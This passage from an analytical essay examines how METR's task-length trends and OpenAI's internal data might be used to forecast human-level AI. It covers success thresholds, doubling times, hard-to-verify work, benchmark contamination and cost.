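In real work, some requests also fail for reasons unrelated to length, because researchers ask for things that turn out to be impossible or describe them badly. If 15% of requests fail for such reasons, an agent must complete 94% of the others to succeed at 80% of all requests. With October's slope, this cuts the measured length for 80% success by a factor of eight, but the length for 50% success by a factor of only 1.7. METR's tasks should have fewer such failures, because METR revises or removes confusing tasks. Naam tries to correct for this difference with his adjustment, and he says the remaining uncertainty does not change his overall conclusions much.

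Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, the growth rate has a large effect on when agents would complete very long tasks with 80% success:

| Doubling time | Source of the rate | One month of work (167 hours) | One year of work (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | METR's November update | 2029 | 2030 |
| 5 months | OpenAI's tasks at 50% success | 2030 | 2032 |
| 7 months | METR's long-run trend | 2032 | 2034 |
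| 19 months | OpenAI's tasks at 80% success | 2041 | 2047 |

The fastest and slowest rates give dates 12 years apart for month-long tasks and 17 years apart for year-long ones, whereas the 33-fold gap in level shifts the dates by only 18 months. But the slowest rate is based on four percentages from a seven-month period, which is far too little data to support a date in the 2040s. Still, it shows that forecasters cannot assume real work follows the benchmark trend at the success rate an employer would want.

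### Work that a program cannot check

The people METR timed and the models it tested mostly worked on tasks with a definite right answer. Before its November update, METR had found that agents did better on this kind of work than on others. According to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), when progress took little effort to verify, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they were significantly weaker when a task required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating what an adversary would do.

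Models also fell short on the judgement tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November, which included designing AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Yet Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar" on that task. A year earlier, models had been "clearly below the bar". The two results are hard to reconcile unless an evaluation can meet METR's bar without being useful.

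The ratings show improvement, but they cannot be turned into a doubling time because the step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" does not correspond to a number of hours. METR's Matt Putz expects trends to remain difficult to establish for work that is hard to check.

A small experiment on complete research projects had similar results. For AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions, then gave agents those questions and thousands of dollars in computing credit. The agents did all the engineering, but *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports that the researchers rejected both results. With only two papers, this evidence is anecdotal and shows more about where agents fail than how often.

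People also still supply most of the ideas at OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they considered central to GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights, and another said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed all the main ideas to people. The change in pretraining is consistent with a fast forecast, but the evidence for it is a few people's recollections of two models.

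The agents can be very useful even without that kind of judgement. In another OpenAI survey, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer using a model from 2024. This preference doesn't necessarily mean they believe the model could do the engineer's whole job.

### Clean tasks and the 50% bar

Witkin bases much of his case against METR's graph on METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. Programs score all the tasks, which leaves little room for value judgements. No task involves working with or competing against other agents. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize a single mistake. The environment usually changes only when the model changes it. METR also scored its longer tasks for "messiness", or how much they share the awkward features of real work, and no model in the 2025 paper succeeded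 at more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks that should have been the headline result.

METR answered in the paper that models improved on the messier tasks at a similar rate. If that holds for real work, messiness delays the date by a fixed number of doublings. But a program can score even METR's messy tasks, so they cannot show how models improve on work that a program can't score. The November judgement tasks address the objection more directly, but they do not yet provide a rate of improvement.

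Witkin also reports that public solutions exist for about a third of the tasks in the collection that supplied most of METR's suite. Models may have seen these solutions in training. This could affect the trend's slope as well as its level, because larger models tend to memorise more of their training data. The tasks METR added in January 2026 may reduce the problem, but only if their solutions have stayed private.

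In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects mainly to the 50% success rate. He considers unreliability the central problem with today's AI, and a chart that requires only 50% success cannot show whether that problem is going away. How much a stricter standard shortens the time horizon depends on how steeply success falls with task length. With the steepness METR's figures imply for Opus 4.5, the 95% time horizon is under two minutes, about 1/160 of the 50% horizon. A forecast that requires 95% success therefore needs 7.3 more doublings, which take a little over two years at 3.6 months each.

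METR also publishes 80% time horizons, and in its 2025 paper they doubled about as fast as the 50% ones. On that evidence, requiring higher reliability delays the date without slowing the trend. OpenAI's flattening curve is evidence against this. If agents keep improving faster on long tasks than they become reliable on short ones, time horizons will grow more slowly at each stricter standard, and Marcus's objection will matter much more over twenty years than the 7.3 doublings imply.

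Whether 50% is a low bar also depends on how hard the work is to check. If three attempts each have an independent 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%. If a program can recognise the right answer, three attempts are almost as good as one by a reliable worker. Otherwise, an expert may have to read all three. The attempts may also fail for the same reason, which would make the chance of success lower than 87.5%.

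Marcus also complains that the chart covers only software. A 16-hour time horizon does not mean that Mythos Preview can do most things a person can do in 16 hours. His example is watching a new two-hour film and discussing its plot sensibly. METR's staff agree that people overinterpret the chart. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes METR researcher Sydney Von Arx as saying that people were "reading too much into the graph" in a number of ways.

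### What a forecast of human-level AI would need

Forecasting human-level AI from task lengths would require measuring a representative sample of work from many occupations. OpenAI's data are not representative even of AI research, because they include only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output in September. A better sample would be drawn from everything people do in a job, including the work they currently keep for themselves.

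The human completion times would have to come from people who know the job, and experts would have to grade the work that programs cannot grade. Both are expensive. The tasks would also need the instructions, colleagues and interruptions that come with real work, because an agent has not replaced a worker if a manager must rewrite every request for it.

Some definitions of human-level AI include cost, which the time horizon doesn't measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition allows the AI to cost at most five times as much as human labour. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, which would come to $600,000 over 250 working days, and the heaviest users spent nearly ten times as much. These sums buy far more of some kinds of work, such as routine code, than one worker produces, but perhaps none of other kinds.

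The separate kinds of work then have to be combined into one date. If the definition requires AI to match people at every kind of work, the date is the latest of the separate dates:

date = the latest, over all kinds of work i, of [today + dᵢ × log₂(targetᵢ / present levelᵢ)]

Here each kind of work has its own doubling time dᵢ, present level and target. Suppose nine kinds of work start at 16 minutes and double every 3.6 months, while a tenth starts at the same level and doubles every 19 months. The nine reach month-long tasks in 2029, but the combined date, when all ten have reached them, is 2041. Averaging the ten growth rates would give a combined date of 2030, because the slow rate that determines the date is only one of the ten being averaged.

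The forecast date for human-level AI is earlier if the definition requires most kinds of work rather than all of them, and the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder requires only programming. A trend in software tasks could also be enough to date human-level AI if AI that automates AI research quickly learns everything else. But AI research includes choosing questions and judging results, so that forecast would still need evidence about work the benchmark mostly leaves out.
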